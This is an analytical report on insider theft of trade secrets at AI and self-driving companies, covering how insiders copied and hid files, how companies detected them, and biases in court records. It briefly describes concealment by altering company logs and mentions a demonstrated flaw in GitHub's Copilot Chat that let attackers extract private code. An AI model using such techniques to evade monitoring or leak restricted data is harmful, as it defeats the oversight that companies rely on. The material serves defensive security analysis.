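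The theft itself was level 0, since Sharp used access he already had, but concealing it took more skill. He changed the company's log retention policies and renamed session files so that his activity appeared to be his coworkers'. He then joined the team investigating the breach and, while working on it, anonymously demanded a ransom of 50 bitcoin, worth about $1.9 million. When the company refused to pay, he published some of the files.

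Sharp's changes to the logs took level 2 skill. He changed the company's own copies, so he had to know where its systems recorded his activity and how to alter those records. Nothing in the prosecutors' account suggests that he found a new flaw or built a tool, which would have made it level 3. Levandowski and Xuechen Li, if the accounts of their conduct are right, removed records from their own laptops and left their companies' copies intact.

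Access and motive mattered as well as skill. A lidar engineer with Sharp's knowledge could not have changed Google's logs without administrator rights. Sharp also had more need to hide, because someone who sends a ransom note knows there will be an investigation, whereas a departing engineer can hope that nobody will look.

FBI agents nonetheless searched his home in March 2021, about three months after the theft. In February 2023 he pleaded guilty to wire fraud, intentionally damaging a protected computer and lying to the FBI. The charges he admitted did not include theft of trade secrets. That May a judge sentenced him to six years, by far the longest sentence in the fifteen cases, presumably more because of the extortion and the false news stories he planted, which preceded a $4 billion fall in the company's market value, than because of his technique.

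### How RAND and AI companies define a skilled insider

Most published security standards classify insiders by what they can reach, which gives very different results from grading what they do.

The most widely used categories of attacker come from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) sorts attackers into five levels of "operational capacity". The lowest is roughly one person with limited security expertise, a few days and up to $1,000. The highest is roughly a thousand world-class experts with years to work and up to $1 billion.

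RAND puts insiders in the third category, together with criminal groups equivalent to ten experienced professionals who have several months and up to $1 million. It recognizes that insiders have much less expertise and money, but puts both in the same category because a company has to invest about as much to defend itself against either.

Under that definition, everyone in the table who was an employee at the time belongs in the third category, although the techniques they used were well within the ability of someone in the first. RAND rates people by how hard they are to stop, and even a simple theft can be expensive to prevent. For the security level meant to stop insiders, its 2026 report recommends formal data classification, a programme for detecting insider threats and divided networks, and warns that staff will notice the constraints.

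The 2026 report also fits these cases more closely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts which methods of attack were feasible for each category of attacker. The experts rated attacks involving former employees, exposed passwords or badly configured systems as feasible even for the least capable attackers. The researchers say this is because such methods depend mainly on human and procedural failures by the defender. That explanation fits Liu's case well, if Apple's account is right. The ratings are expert judgements, though, and don't measure how often such attacks succeed.

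Their example of a former employee is odd because it is evidently Ding, who still worked at Google when he made the uploads described in the charges.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, classified insiders by access rather than technical skill in the May 2025 version of its safety policy. It used "basic insider risk" for people without access to the systems that process model weights, and "sophisticated insider risk" for people who had such access or could request it temporarily. Someone in Xuechen Li's position, who helped train his company's main model, would probably have counted as sophisticated even if all he did was drag a folder into a cloud account.

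The definition mattered because that version excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that Anthropic's security standard had to cover. Anthropic reasoned that some of the catastrophes it was trying to prevent would require large numbers of people to get a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a way around the safeguards than through theft. The others did not depend on stolen weights at all. This argument is reasonable for catastrophes, but it hardly applies to commercial theft, which a single employee can carry out.

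Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, no longer divides insiders into basic and sophisticated. It recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, developers across the industry should show that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access", including the chief executive, could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic states that it can't commit to following this recommendation alone. At that stage, it plans to collect logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by employees and AI systems.

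Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also addresses severe risks from powerful models, not trade secrets in general. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version introduced a "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's second security level. RAND would not expect its second level alone to stop an insider.

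### AI assistants in the record

In November 2026 Dorsia, a members-only hospitality platform, alleged in a New York state court that a former senior engineer had used Claude to plan his move to Rumor, a rival start-up. According to Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move*, Dorsia said Claude warned him that he would be "toast" if he took the platform's confidential information with him, and that he ignored the warnings.

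If this is true, the engineer's use of Claude helped Dorsia more than it helped him. He allegedly used an account that Dorsia paid for, which may be how Dorsia learned of the conversations. The warnings could help Dorsia argue that he acted wilfully, which can increase damages. The allegation is about planning a departure, and nothing in Law360's summary suggests that Claude helped him copy or hide files.

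Apple's disputed allegation that Liu had an AI agent run simulations of a schematic concerns how the material was used, which comes after the four graded steps. So neither lawsuit, as publicly reported, includes an allegation that an AI assistant got material out of a company.

Help from a human expert or an AI would have made little difference to access or transfer in most of these cases, because both succeeded without it. It would matter more to someone seeking material that their own account could not open, such as model weights. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, concludes that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. It could therefore let an engineer with no security background use level 2 or 3 methods.

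AI may also change how thieves collect secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a company's own coding assistant may have access to more of its code than any one employee does, and could reveal restricted parts to people without permission to see them. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let attackers extract code and passwords from private repositories. An employee who got restricted code by asking an assistant for help would need no skill, so AI could make some thefts more serious without raising their skill grade above 0.

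Advice would have helped the accused most with concealment. But it would not have given them the control Sharp had over the logs, and no technical skill would have stopped a colleague from noticing Chen's camera. Asking an assistant for help also creates another record, as allegedly happened with Dorsia's engineer.

The most useful advice in any of these cases may have come from people rather than AI assistants. The internal document on Apple's exit checks that OpenAI allegedly showed its recruits was marked "Need to Know", according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. A general-purpose assistant could explain how companies usually monitor staff, but it would not normally have information on what Apple checks when a particular engineer resigns.

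## What exposed the thefts, and how long it took

In nine of the fifteen cases, it is known how the owner first became suspicious. These cases include ten discoveries, because Google made two about Linwei Ding, three weeks apart. Security monitoring or a routine log review led to three of the ten. The other seven began when someone noticed something odd, the accused made a mistake, or the company was looking into another matter.

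It is unknown how Tesla discovered the copying by Guangzhi Cao, Yatskov and Zhongjie Li, how xAI found out about Jimmy Fraiture, how X found out about Yao Yue, or how OpenAI found out about the engineer who returned to Apple.

### What raised suspicion and what proved the copying

| Discovery | What raised suspicion | Type | Records that showed the copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samaneh Ghandali, Google | Google's security systems detected her activity | Automated alert | Google's records of her transfers |
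| Ding's last upload, Google | Google detected it within six days | Automated alert (probably) | Google's records of the upload |
| Xuechen Li, xAI | Staff read the security software's logs | Routine log review | The same logs |
| Jizhong Chen, Apple | A colleague saw his camera | Colleague | Photographs and a backup on his own devices |
| Xiaolang Zhang, Apple | His supervisor found him evasive | Colleague | Database logs and his wife's laptop |
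| Ding's earlier uploads, Google | Google learned of his talk in Beijing | Outsider (probably) | Google's network logs and his cloud account |
| Mohammad Moniruzzaman, Valeo | He showed source code on a video call | Accident | Valeo's IT audit |
| Anthony Levandowski, Google | Engineers kept leaving to join him | Another investigation | Server logs and his laptops |
| Weibao Wang, Apple | Zhang's case (probably) | Another investigation | Database logs and devices at his home |
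| Chang Liu, Apple | Messages on a colleague's laptop | Another investigation | Server logs |

Both entries for Ding are partly guesswork, because prosecutors did not explain how Google detected the December upload or learned of the Beijing talk. Google's investigators may have found out about the talk themselves, since they had questioned Ding three weeks earlier. In that case, Google's monitoring would have contributed to both discoveries.

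Liu's entry is better supported. Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026) reported that Apple found the login bug while investigating internal messages.

In nine of the ten discoveries, the owner apparently had its own record of at least part of the copying. Chen is the exception, because Apple's investigators found their evidence on his devices. Companies mostly used their logs to confirm a suspicion that came from somewhere else.

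Levandowski's new employer, Uber, knew something was wrong before Google, his old one, did. Before the purchase of Otto closed in August 2016, Uber's investigators learned that he had possessed five disks of Google's data, according to Fortune's *Waymo v Uber* (2018). Google did not find his download until around October.

Older cases from other industries also suggest that people often notice first. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division keeps a database of insider crimes. Collins, Spooner and colleagues (2013), in *Spotlight On*, used it to study 29 thefts from American organisations for the benefit of foreign ones. They summarised six of the cases, and three of the summaries explain how the owner found out:

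- A manufacturer interviewed a job applicant who had worked for a foreign company, and discovered that the company had been paying one of its own engineers for secrets. This had gone on for more than five years.
- A foreign competitor's technology improved too quickly, and an employee of the victim reported a colleague.
- A co-worker noticed that a chemist was unusually interested in a foreign competitor. When the chemist resigned abruptly a few weeks later, the company examined the returned laptop and found a hidden file containing 44 gigabytes of data it had not authorised him to copy.

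Three examples are too few to establish how often this happens, and monitoring software has changed a lot since 2013. But the first case, in which the engineer sent material by fax as well as email, would still be hard for a modern system to detect.

### How long discovery took

The detection delay in the table is the time from the first known copying to the owner's discovery of it. A range means that only the month of discovery is known or, for Liu, that the date is inferred.

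| Case | First known copying | Discovery | Working | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, files | 28 April 2018 | 1 or 2 May 2018 | 2 days left in April + 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 days |
| Ding, last upload | 2 December 2023 | By 8 December 2023 | 8 − 2 | 6 days at most |
| Xuechen Li | 25 July 2025 | 11 August 2025 | 6 days left in July + 11 | 17 days |
| Wang | 14 April 2018 | May 2018 | 16 days left in April + 1 to 31 | 17 to 47 days |
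| Liu | About 9 February 2026 | 16 April to 10 July 2026 | Day 40 of the year to day 106 or 191 | 66 to 151 days |
| Levandowski, lidar designs | 11 December 2015 | Around October 2016 | 20 days left in 2015 + 275 to 305 | 295 to 325 days |
| Ding, earlier uploads | 21 May 2022 | 29 December 2023 | 365 days to 21 May 2023 + 222 | 587 days |
| Chen | Unknown | January 2019 | He joined the project in June 2018 | Unknown, about 7 months at most |
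| Moniruzzaman | 2021 | 2022 | No exact dates | Unknown, probably several months |
| Samaneh Ghandali | Unknown | August 2023 | No start date | Unknown |
| The other six | Unknown | Unknown | None | Unknown |

An average of these figures would not mean much. The median of the seven known delays is Wang's, at 17 to 47 days. But one of the charges against him dates the copying to August 2016, which would make his delay the longest, at 628 to 658 days. The median would then be Liu's, at 66 to 151 days.

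The delay depends on how early the person started as well as how well the company was watching. Ding began uploading 584 days before he resigned, and Google found the uploads three days after he resigned. Levandowski downloaded the lidar designs only 47 days before he resigned, but Google took another 248 to 278 days after that to find the download. The total delay was much longer in Ding's case, but Google was far slower to check Levandowski's records after he left, even though he had run the lidar team.

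The short delay in Zhang's case also makes Apple look a little quicker at detecting theft than it was, because it covers only the files. By his account, he had taken the hardware at least a month before Apple found out.

Which date counts as the discovery can also matter legally. Uber argued that Waymo had failed to limit its losses. Waymo replied that it had sued "within weeks of obtaining evidence" of misappropriation, according to an order in *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al* (US District Court for the Northern District of California). Waymo was counting from the supplier's stray email of 13 December 2016, 72 days before the lawsuit. Counting from the October log search would add six to ten weeks.

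### Why the logs did not expose the thefts sooner

Insider theft is hard to detect mainly because it looks like ordinary work. According to a chapter of CERT's guide to insider threats, published by InformIT, these insiders steal the same information they use in their normal jobs. A review by Shaw and Stock, commissioned by the security company Symantec, found that 75 per cent of insiders took material they were authorised to see, SecurityWeek reported. Even the engineer who designed Google's lidar server saw nothing alarming in Levandowski's download.

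Looking for activity at unusual hours would not help much. Collins and colleagues knew the time of the theft in 20 of their cases, and in 14 of those the insider stole only during working hours. Looking for people who take material unrelated to their jobs is more promising. In 18 of the 23 cases where they knew what the insider's job covered, the insider also took unrelated material. A company would need an accurate list of what each engineer is working on, and the check would be less useful against someone like Xuechen Li, whose job covered all of xAI's technology.

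Even a good rule for flagging unusual downloads can produce too many alerts to investigate properly. About 2,700 people could open at least one of the databases for Apple's car project. Suppose a rule flagged 1 per cent of them, an invented figure, each working day. That would be 27 alerts a day, or 6,750 over a year of 250 working days. Prosecutors have charged three engineers with thefts from the project that took place within about a year, so even if the rule caught all three, there would be 2,250 alerts for every case. At a tenth of that rate, there would still be 225.

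One response is to combine several weak signals. *Keeping Insiders Out* (2009), from the security professionals' association ASIS, described research on programs that would do this, by a team that included the specialist Grimaila. Someone who tries to open another person's folder may have made a mistake, but several odd actions together are more suspicious. Grimaila said that many security professionals did not make full use of their logs, and the article noted that storing them all takes a lot of space. Zhang's bulk downloads and night visit to the lab during his leave are the kind of signals such a program could have combined. AI can now read far more log entries than human analysts can, but it would still have to infer why someone copied a file.

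Changes to the files, as in Ding's and Li's cases, explain fewer of the missed thefts, because Google also overlooked Levandowski's download of unaltered files. *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases* (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011) examined 50 thefts from the CERT database and found clear information about concealment in only six. One programmer at an investment bank used a script to compress, encrypt and rename source code before uploading it. The case files show nothing so elaborate for most of the others.

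Companies often don't look for theft until the employee resigns. At the chemical company DuPont, an employee named Min began downloading large numbers of documents in August 2005 and announced in December that he was leaving. The IT staff noticed the downloads only after his announcement, according to TaoSecurity's *Combat Insider Threats with Nontechnical Means* (2007). TaoSecurity reasonably counts this as a non-technical discovery, because the announcement prompted the search.

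### Would a check at resignation have worked?

Checking people who leave takes much less work than investigating every alert. If a tenth of the 2,700 people with access to Apple's databases left in a year, Apple would do 270 reviews instead of 6,750. These checks are also well timed, since CERT found that most insiders who steal intellectual property do it within 30 days of leaving. Hanley and colleagues therefore recommended closer monitoring of people who have given notice. Collins and colleagues advised companies to keep logs of access to buildings and critical files for at least a month, and to name someone in advance to review them whenever an employee resigns.

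Applying that advice to these cases gives mixed results. Suppose that each company had read the previous 30 days of logs on the day the engineer resigned:

- **Xuechen Li and Zhang:** the reviewer would have seen the copying, which was three days old in Li's case and two days old in Zhang's.
- **Levandowski:** the reviewer would have seen some of his Google Drive downloads from January 2016, but not the lidar designs he had downloaded 47 days earlier.
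- **Ding:** the reviewer would have seen the upload of 2 December, which Google already knew about. The last of the earlier series was 238 days old.
- **Wang and Liu:** the reviewer would have been too early. The charges date most of Wang's files to after he gave notice, and Liu allegedly found the open storage 18 days after his last day.
- **Chen:** there would have been no review, because he had not resigned.

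A second check a month after an employee's last day would have covered Wang and the start of Liu's downloads. Google had the 19 months of records it needed to reconstruct what Ding did. A company that deleted its logs after CERT's minimum of one month could not have done so. A reviewer could also see a log entry without recognising a theft, though an unusual download is easier to question when the person who made it has just resigned.

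Hanley and colleagues found that 47 per cent of the insiders who emailed material out also used another method, and suggested that analysts check other channels when they suspect someone. Google apparently did not check other channels when it questioned Ding on 8 December 2023.

For their CERT study, Hanley and colleagues deliberately chose cases that would probably have left traces on a computer or network, so the study can't show how many thefts leave none. The age of the CERT studies matters more for the methods of theft than for the timing. In the 2011 study, insiders who used removable media most often used writable CDs, whereas most of the engineers in the AI and autonomous-vehicle cases used cloud accounts or AirDrop.

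### What companies asked people to sign

Several companies asked the person for a written assurance before they had searched their own records thoroughly.

| Document | What the company asked for | What it checked | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's deletion affidavit, December 2023 | A statement that he had deleted all copies of Google's information | It questioned him about one upload | More than 1,000 files in another account, his two companies and the false badge scans |
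| Samaneh Ghandali's affidavit, after August 2023 | A statement that she had shared nothing outside Google | Unknown | Files on chat channels and personal devices (alleged) |
| Xuechen Li's exit certificate, 1 August 2025 | A statement that he had searched for and returned all documents | Nothing further, by xAI's account | An upload made a week earlier |
| Xuechen Li's access agreement, 18 August 2025 | Passwords and permission to copy his devices and accounts | The passwords and devices | The contents of the main account, whose password was missing |
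| Liu's confidentiality reminder, January 2026 | A signature, an exit interview and confirmation that he had returned his devices | Unknown; he did not reply | A laptop and working access to cloud storage |

Google and xAI could have checked Ding's affidavit and Li's exit certificate against logs they already had. The certificate allowed xAI to inspect Li's personal systems, but xAI did not ask to do so until it found the upload ten days later.

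A false assurance can also delay a company's response, as Ding's did when he kept his network access for another three weeks. xAI said in *X.AI Corp. v. Xuechen Li* (2025) that it put off suing Li because he had signed the access agreement and seemed to be cooperating. During the negotiations, he let xAI hold, but not open, two of his laptops and a phone as a sign of good faith. This protected the devices from tampering but did not protect files in an online account.

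According to SecurityWeek, Shaw and Stock found that most of the thieves they studied had signed agreements about intellectual property. Many companies require every employee to sign one, so most thieves would have signed even if the agreements deterred many other people. To measure deterrence, researchers would have to compare theft rates at companies with and without the agreements.

The main benefit of having departing employees sign a form is probably legal. Collins and colleagues recommend that they sign their intellectual property agreement again, partly because it may make prosecution easier and show that the company took care. A form may also prompt an honest employee to return a forgotten folder, but someone who took files deliberately can still sign it.

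Refusing to sign exit documents is only weak evidence of theft. Apple's complaint (2026) alleges that OpenAI told recruits they "won't sign anything at the exit interview" and should let OpenAI know quickly if Apple asked them to. Apple presents this as a way to avoid scrutiny, but an employee may reasonably want legal advice before signing a new document when leaving. Even without Liu's signature, Apple could look for a missing laptop or test whether his access still worked.

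Assurances are more useful when the side giving them has to allow an inspection. xAI found the gaps in Li's access agreement within ten days because it tried to use what he had given it. Apple obtained a similar arrangement in its lawsuit against OpenAI. The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) reports that Judge Edward Davila approved an agreement on 16 October 2026 that gave the defendants 14 days to submit forensic images of devices and accounts containing Apple's information to Apple's expert. The images could show which files are there and when someone opened them, though the order does not decide whether anyone took trade secrets.

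## What cases that reached court can and cannot show

All fifteen cases are public because someone noticed a possible theft, tied it to a person and decided to act. Thefts that went unnoticed, were never tied to a person or were not pursued are missing from the record, and they may differ from these fifteen. The low skill grades could mean that insiders rarely use harder methods, or that insiders who use them rarely get caught.

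### How thefts drop out of the record

A theft can reach court only if someone notices it. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2005), in *Insider Threats*, raised this problem with a study of people who had attacked their employers' computers. He was unimpressed that most of the attackers were caught, "since those are the ones that were noticed". He added that disruption is much easier to notice than theft. An engineer's copying of a design can go unnoticed because the original is still there.

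The company then has to work out who did it. In a survey of about 400 organisations described in CERT's *2016 U.S. State of Cybercrime Highlights* (2017), 31 per cent said they could not identify the person behind an insider incident, and a quarter said they lacked enough information to take legal action. This stage probably keeps skilled thefts out of court more often than simple ones. For example, nobody would have charged Nickolas Sharp if his changes to Ubiquiti's logs had worked.

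Even a company that has identified a suspect and has good evidence may prefer not to go to court. *Insider Threat Study* (Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore, 2008) lists three reasons why companies may under-report insider incidents: too little damage, too little evidence and fear of bad publicity. According to the security company Proofpoint, 75 per cent of participants in the 2014 edition of the cybercrime survey said they handled these incidents internally, without lawyers or the police. Both sources cover other insider incidents as well as theft of secrets, so the 75 per cent figure may be quite wrong for AI companies, which have more reason to sue when an engineer leaves for a direct rival.

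Disputes that end with a lawyer's letter and the return of some files usually stay private. The public knows that Apple wrote to OpenAI about an engineer named Wang only because Apple later sued over other people.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that insiders commit 100 thefts, 80 by simple methods (levels 0 and 1) and 20 by skilled ones (levels 2 and 3). Companies catch half of the simple thefts and 5 per cent of the skilled ones, and take everyone they catch to court. 40 simple thefts and 1 skilled one then reach court. Skilled thefts are 20 per cent of all thefts but only 2.4 per cent (1 in 41) of those that reach court.

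Other detection rates give very different results:

| Simple thefts caught | Skilled thefts caught | Known cases | Skilled share of known cases | Chance that 15 known cases are all simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 40 simple, 1 skilled | 2.4% | 69% |
| 50% | 25% | 40 simple, 5 skilled | 11% | 17% |
| 10% | 5% | 8 simple, 1 skilled | 11% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 40 simple, 10 skilled | 20% | 4% |
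| 25% | 50% | 20 simple, 10 skilled | 33% | 0.2% |

The distortion depends on the ratio between the detection rates for simple and skilled thefts, not on how high the rates are. Companies that catch 10 per cent of simple thefts and 5 per cent of skilled ones miss at least 90 per cent of all thefts, but their cases show the mix of the two more accurately than the cases in the first row of the table.

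Companies may catch skilled thieves more often, as in the last row. An unfamiliar program on a work laptop may set off an alarm when a cloud upload would not, and Sharp's ransom demand made a serious investigation certain.

The last column is a useful rough check, although it is calculated as if the fifteen cases were random draws from all known cases, which they are not, and it leaves out the 13 steps graded "unknown". If a fifth of thefts were skilled and companies caught them as often as the others, fifteen simple cases in a row would be surprising, but we would expect that result if skilled thieves were ten times less likely to be caught.

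Even in the first row, 40 of the 59 thefts that companies miss used nothing harder than simple evasion. A company worried about missed thefts should therefore probably start by looking for ordinary uploads, unless the skilled thieves are taking something much more valuable.

### Why the record may be roughly right

An engineer who can drag a folder into a cloud account has little reason to write an exploit. If simple methods usually work, few insiders will use anything else, and most court cases will involve simple methods because most thefts do.

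Suppose that only 2 of the 100 thefts are skilled, and that the detection rates are still 50 per cent for simple thefts and 5 per cent for skilled ones. Courts would see, on average, 49 simple cases and 0.1 skilled ones. Simple thefts would make up 99.8 per cent of known cases and 98 per cent of all thefts, so the known cases would closely reflect the actual mix. The chance that fifteen known cases were all simple would be 97 per cent, compared with 69 per cent in the first example. Fifteen cases are far too few to tell which example is closer to reality.

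The known methods got files out, but the owners found out about all of them. The argument that thieves had little need for more skilled methods is therefore weaker for hiding a theft than for copying the files. Linwei Ding might have wanted a better method if he had expected Google to search 19 months of his network activity. Among engineers who copy files they already use at work, it still seems more likely that skilled theft is rare, because most of them apparently hoped that nobody would look. The argument doesn't apply to material that engineers cannot open with their own accounts.

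Evidence from outside the courts could help show which of the two views is right. A company could ask trusted employees to take dummy files, using both simple and skilled methods, and count how many its security team caught. That would measure the ratio directly, at least for that company. Companies could also examine the records and devices of a random sample of departing engineers. If skilled thefts turned up much more often in the sample than in court, the court record would be skewed. This test would still miss any theft skilled enough to fool the examiners.

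Thefts discovered by chance offer some evidence of how common skilled theft is, because a misdirected email or a careless video call can expose a skilled thief as easily as a clumsy one. Seven of the ten discoveries with a known trigger began with something other than security monitoring or a routine log review, and nobody has reported a level 2 method in any of the seven. If a fifth of all thefts were skilled, the chance of finding none among seven would be about 21 per cent (0.8⁷). This slightly favours the view that skilled theft is rare. However, the owners mostly needed logs to confirm their suspicions, and a thief who had altered the logs might have left them without that evidence.

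### How many cases there are

Nobody has a reliable count of thefts, only of lawsuits and prosecutions. CRA, a consulting firm whose staff testify about damages, counted a record 1,552 new federal trade-secret lawsuits in 2025, 20 per cent more than in 2024 (*Trade Secret Litigation Watch*, 2026). The number in California's federal courts rose from 120 to 208 (Daily Journal, *Boom times for trade secret cases and antitrust settlements*, 2026).

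AI-related lawsuits are growing faster, though from a small base. CRA's *Trade Secret Litigation Watch* (2025) found 36 in the first half of 2025, compared with 20 in the first half of 2024. The firm later reported a 92 per cent rise from the first half of 2025. If it counted the same way and was comparing the second half of the year with the first, there were about 69 in the second half and 105 in all of 2025, or 7 per cent of all federal trade-secret lawsuits.

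That count came from searching complaints for the words "artificial intelligence". The search would include a dispute over a customer list if the company described its product as using AI, and it would miss a complaint that mentioned only "machine learning" or "self-driving". Part of the growth may come from companies using the phrase more often.

Lawsuits continued in 2026 with Apple's case against OpenAI, OpenAI's countersuit and Dorsia's case against its former engineer. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute the trend to fierce competition for engineers and the lack of other legal protection for AI technology. Either could lead to more lawsuits without any increase in theft, and so could better logs.

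Prosecutions are far rarer. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made theft of trade secrets and economic espionage federal crimes. *§ 5.04 Prosecutions Under the EEA* (2020) lists 188 prosecutions for theft and 18 for espionage from 1996 to 2019, an average of fewer than nine a year. TRAC, a Syracuse University project that tracks federal enforcement, showed six prosecutions and three convictions for theft of trade secrets in fiscal 2026, as of August. These counts leave out people whom prosecutors charge only with other crimes, such as wire fraud, so a case like that of Sharp, the most skilled insider described here, could easily be missing.

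Six of the fifteen cases led to criminal charges in the United States, a far higher proportion than among trade-secret disputes generally. The well-known cases are therefore unusual even among cases that reach court.

### Which cases prosecutors choose

All but Levandowski's of those six prosecutions involve a Chinese company or, in the Ghandali and Khosravi case, a trip to Iran. The law firm Perkins Coie found that 45 per cent of federal trade-secret cases filed in 2009 had an alleged foreign recipient, compared with over 83 per cent in 2015. The rise seems more likely to reflect a change in prosecutors' priorities than a change in the thieves. An engineer who takes the same files to a local rival is more likely to face a civil lawsuit or no legal action.

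Some defendants may not have stolen anything. In 2015 prosecutors charged Xiaoxing Xi, a professor at Temple University, with wire fraud for allegedly sending out schematics of a device called a pocket heater. They dropped the charges after it turned out that the drawings showed a different device. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* examined a random sample of 136 Economic Espionage Act cases from 1997 to 2015, with 187 defendants. It concluded that Chinese and other Asian defendants were twice as likely to be innocent as defendants of other races. It considered both bias and benign explanations for the difference. Counting innocent people as thieves would make thieves look less skilled, since innocent people have no reason to use difficult methods.

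The number of espionage cases may soon change for reasons unrelated to the amount of theft. Ritti (2026), in *Congress takes aim at familiar foil in US economic espionage prosecutions*, reported that Congress was considering changes to statutory language that has frustrated the Justice Department. If the changes make the link to a foreign government easier to prove, prosecutors could bring more espionage charges over the same conduct.

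### Why both sides shade their accounts

A company that sues has to show that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, and it benefits from making the theft sound serious. After OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss xAI's first complaint, xAI filed a longer one. According to Beck Reed Riden, the new complaint added that only a small group could access the model's code, that staff needed a second proof of identity for cloud storage, and that xAI limited outside transfers and monitored unusual downloads. If these claims and xAI's account of Xuechen Li are all true, the measures did not stop him from uploading the code.

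Companies also have reasons to leave details out of a complaint. Complaints are normally public, and a detailed account of how someone got past the monitoring would help others do the same. Apple did not explain the login bug that it says Chang Liu used. Some of the steps graded "unknown" could therefore have taken more skill than the public documents show.

Employers have an incentive to make a thief sound skilled, so the low skill grades are more believable. When a company's lawyers describe a method as simple as an upload to a personal iCloud account, that is probably what happened.

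Defendants gain from making access sound careless and copying sound routine, as Ding's lawyers did at trial and OpenAI has done in its dispute with Apple. They can also accuse the owner of suing in bad faith. If the court agrees, the Defend Trade Secrets Act lets it order the owner to pay the defendant's legal fees, which OpenAI requested in its answer to xAI's complaint. Beck Reed Riden explains that most courts require both a baseless claim and an improper motive, and that such awards are rare. The risk of having to pay these fees is therefore unlikely to deter owners much from overstating their complaints.

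A trial would test both accounts, but few cases get that far. Of the 674 federal trade-secret cases that ended in the first half of 2025, CRA classed about 65 per cent as likely settlements. Judges decided 34 before trial, and only 20, or 3 per cent, went to trial. The party claiming theft won 16 of the 20. Parties often settle or drop their weaker cases before trial, so this 80 per cent win rate does not show what share of all accusations are true. ABA Journal's *Record number of trade secret case filed in 2025, new report says* notes that cases now settle less often and take longer, so courts may eventually test more of the facts.

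Some accusations are dropped without even a settlement. In early 2026 the financial research company AlphaSense sued its competitor Daloopa, accusing two employees of taking secrets about an AI tool. A New York court refused a temporary restraining order, and AlphaSense withdrew the case after a hearing on a longer injunction, according to the business chamber EACCNY. Daloopa had argued that AlphaSense never specified its secrets. The withdrawal does not show whether the employees took anything.

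Of the fifteen cases, Ding's is the only one that an American jury has decided.

### Proving that a secret was used in a model

Court records are better evidence of copying than of use, and the difference is greater in AI cases. In older software cases, the owner could sometimes find traces of its code by examining a rival's product. Autodesk, which makes design software, alleged that a rival's program had the same oddities and bugs as its own, which engineers working independently would be unlikely to reproduce. The judge let the claim go ahead.

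The self-driving car company WeRide accused its former chief executive and its former head of hardware of taking source code to a new company, AllRide. Ten weeks after the hardware head left, AllRide demonstrated advanced driving abilities that WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed independently so fast. AllRide also put its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors put it elsewhere. The expert said WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar there. In 2019 the court found this evidence enough for a preliminary injunction.

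Neither approach works well for a language model, because a stolen training method would not produce a recognisable bug or visible hardware such as a roof radar. Beck Reed Riden points out that AI companies release new capabilities all the time, so a sudden improvement is weak evidence of theft. Engineers can also now have AI write much of their code, so fast development is less suspicious than it was in WeRide's case. The firm suggests checking a rival's patents and published papers for signs of the secret, but a company that keeps its training methods confidential may publish neither.

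Better evidence would be in the rival's own systems, but the trade secret's owner usually can't see it without first defeating a motion to dismiss. Courts have not made this easier in AI cases, as xAI found when it sued OpenAI.

A trade secret can also stop being useful before the case is over. *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* (Brown, 2026) discusses a Texas lawsuit by CreateAI, a former developer of self-driving trucks, against Bot Auto, a truck company founded by CreateAI's former chief executive. The claimed secrets include methods of categorising and labelling road data to train a driving system. Such methods may be worth much less to a company whose newer kind of model learns differently. If Bot Auto's trucks work differently, the company may never have used the methods, or it may have learned from them and then stopped using them.

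A lack of proven use in AI cases is weak evidence that the people who took the files, or their new employers, did not use them.
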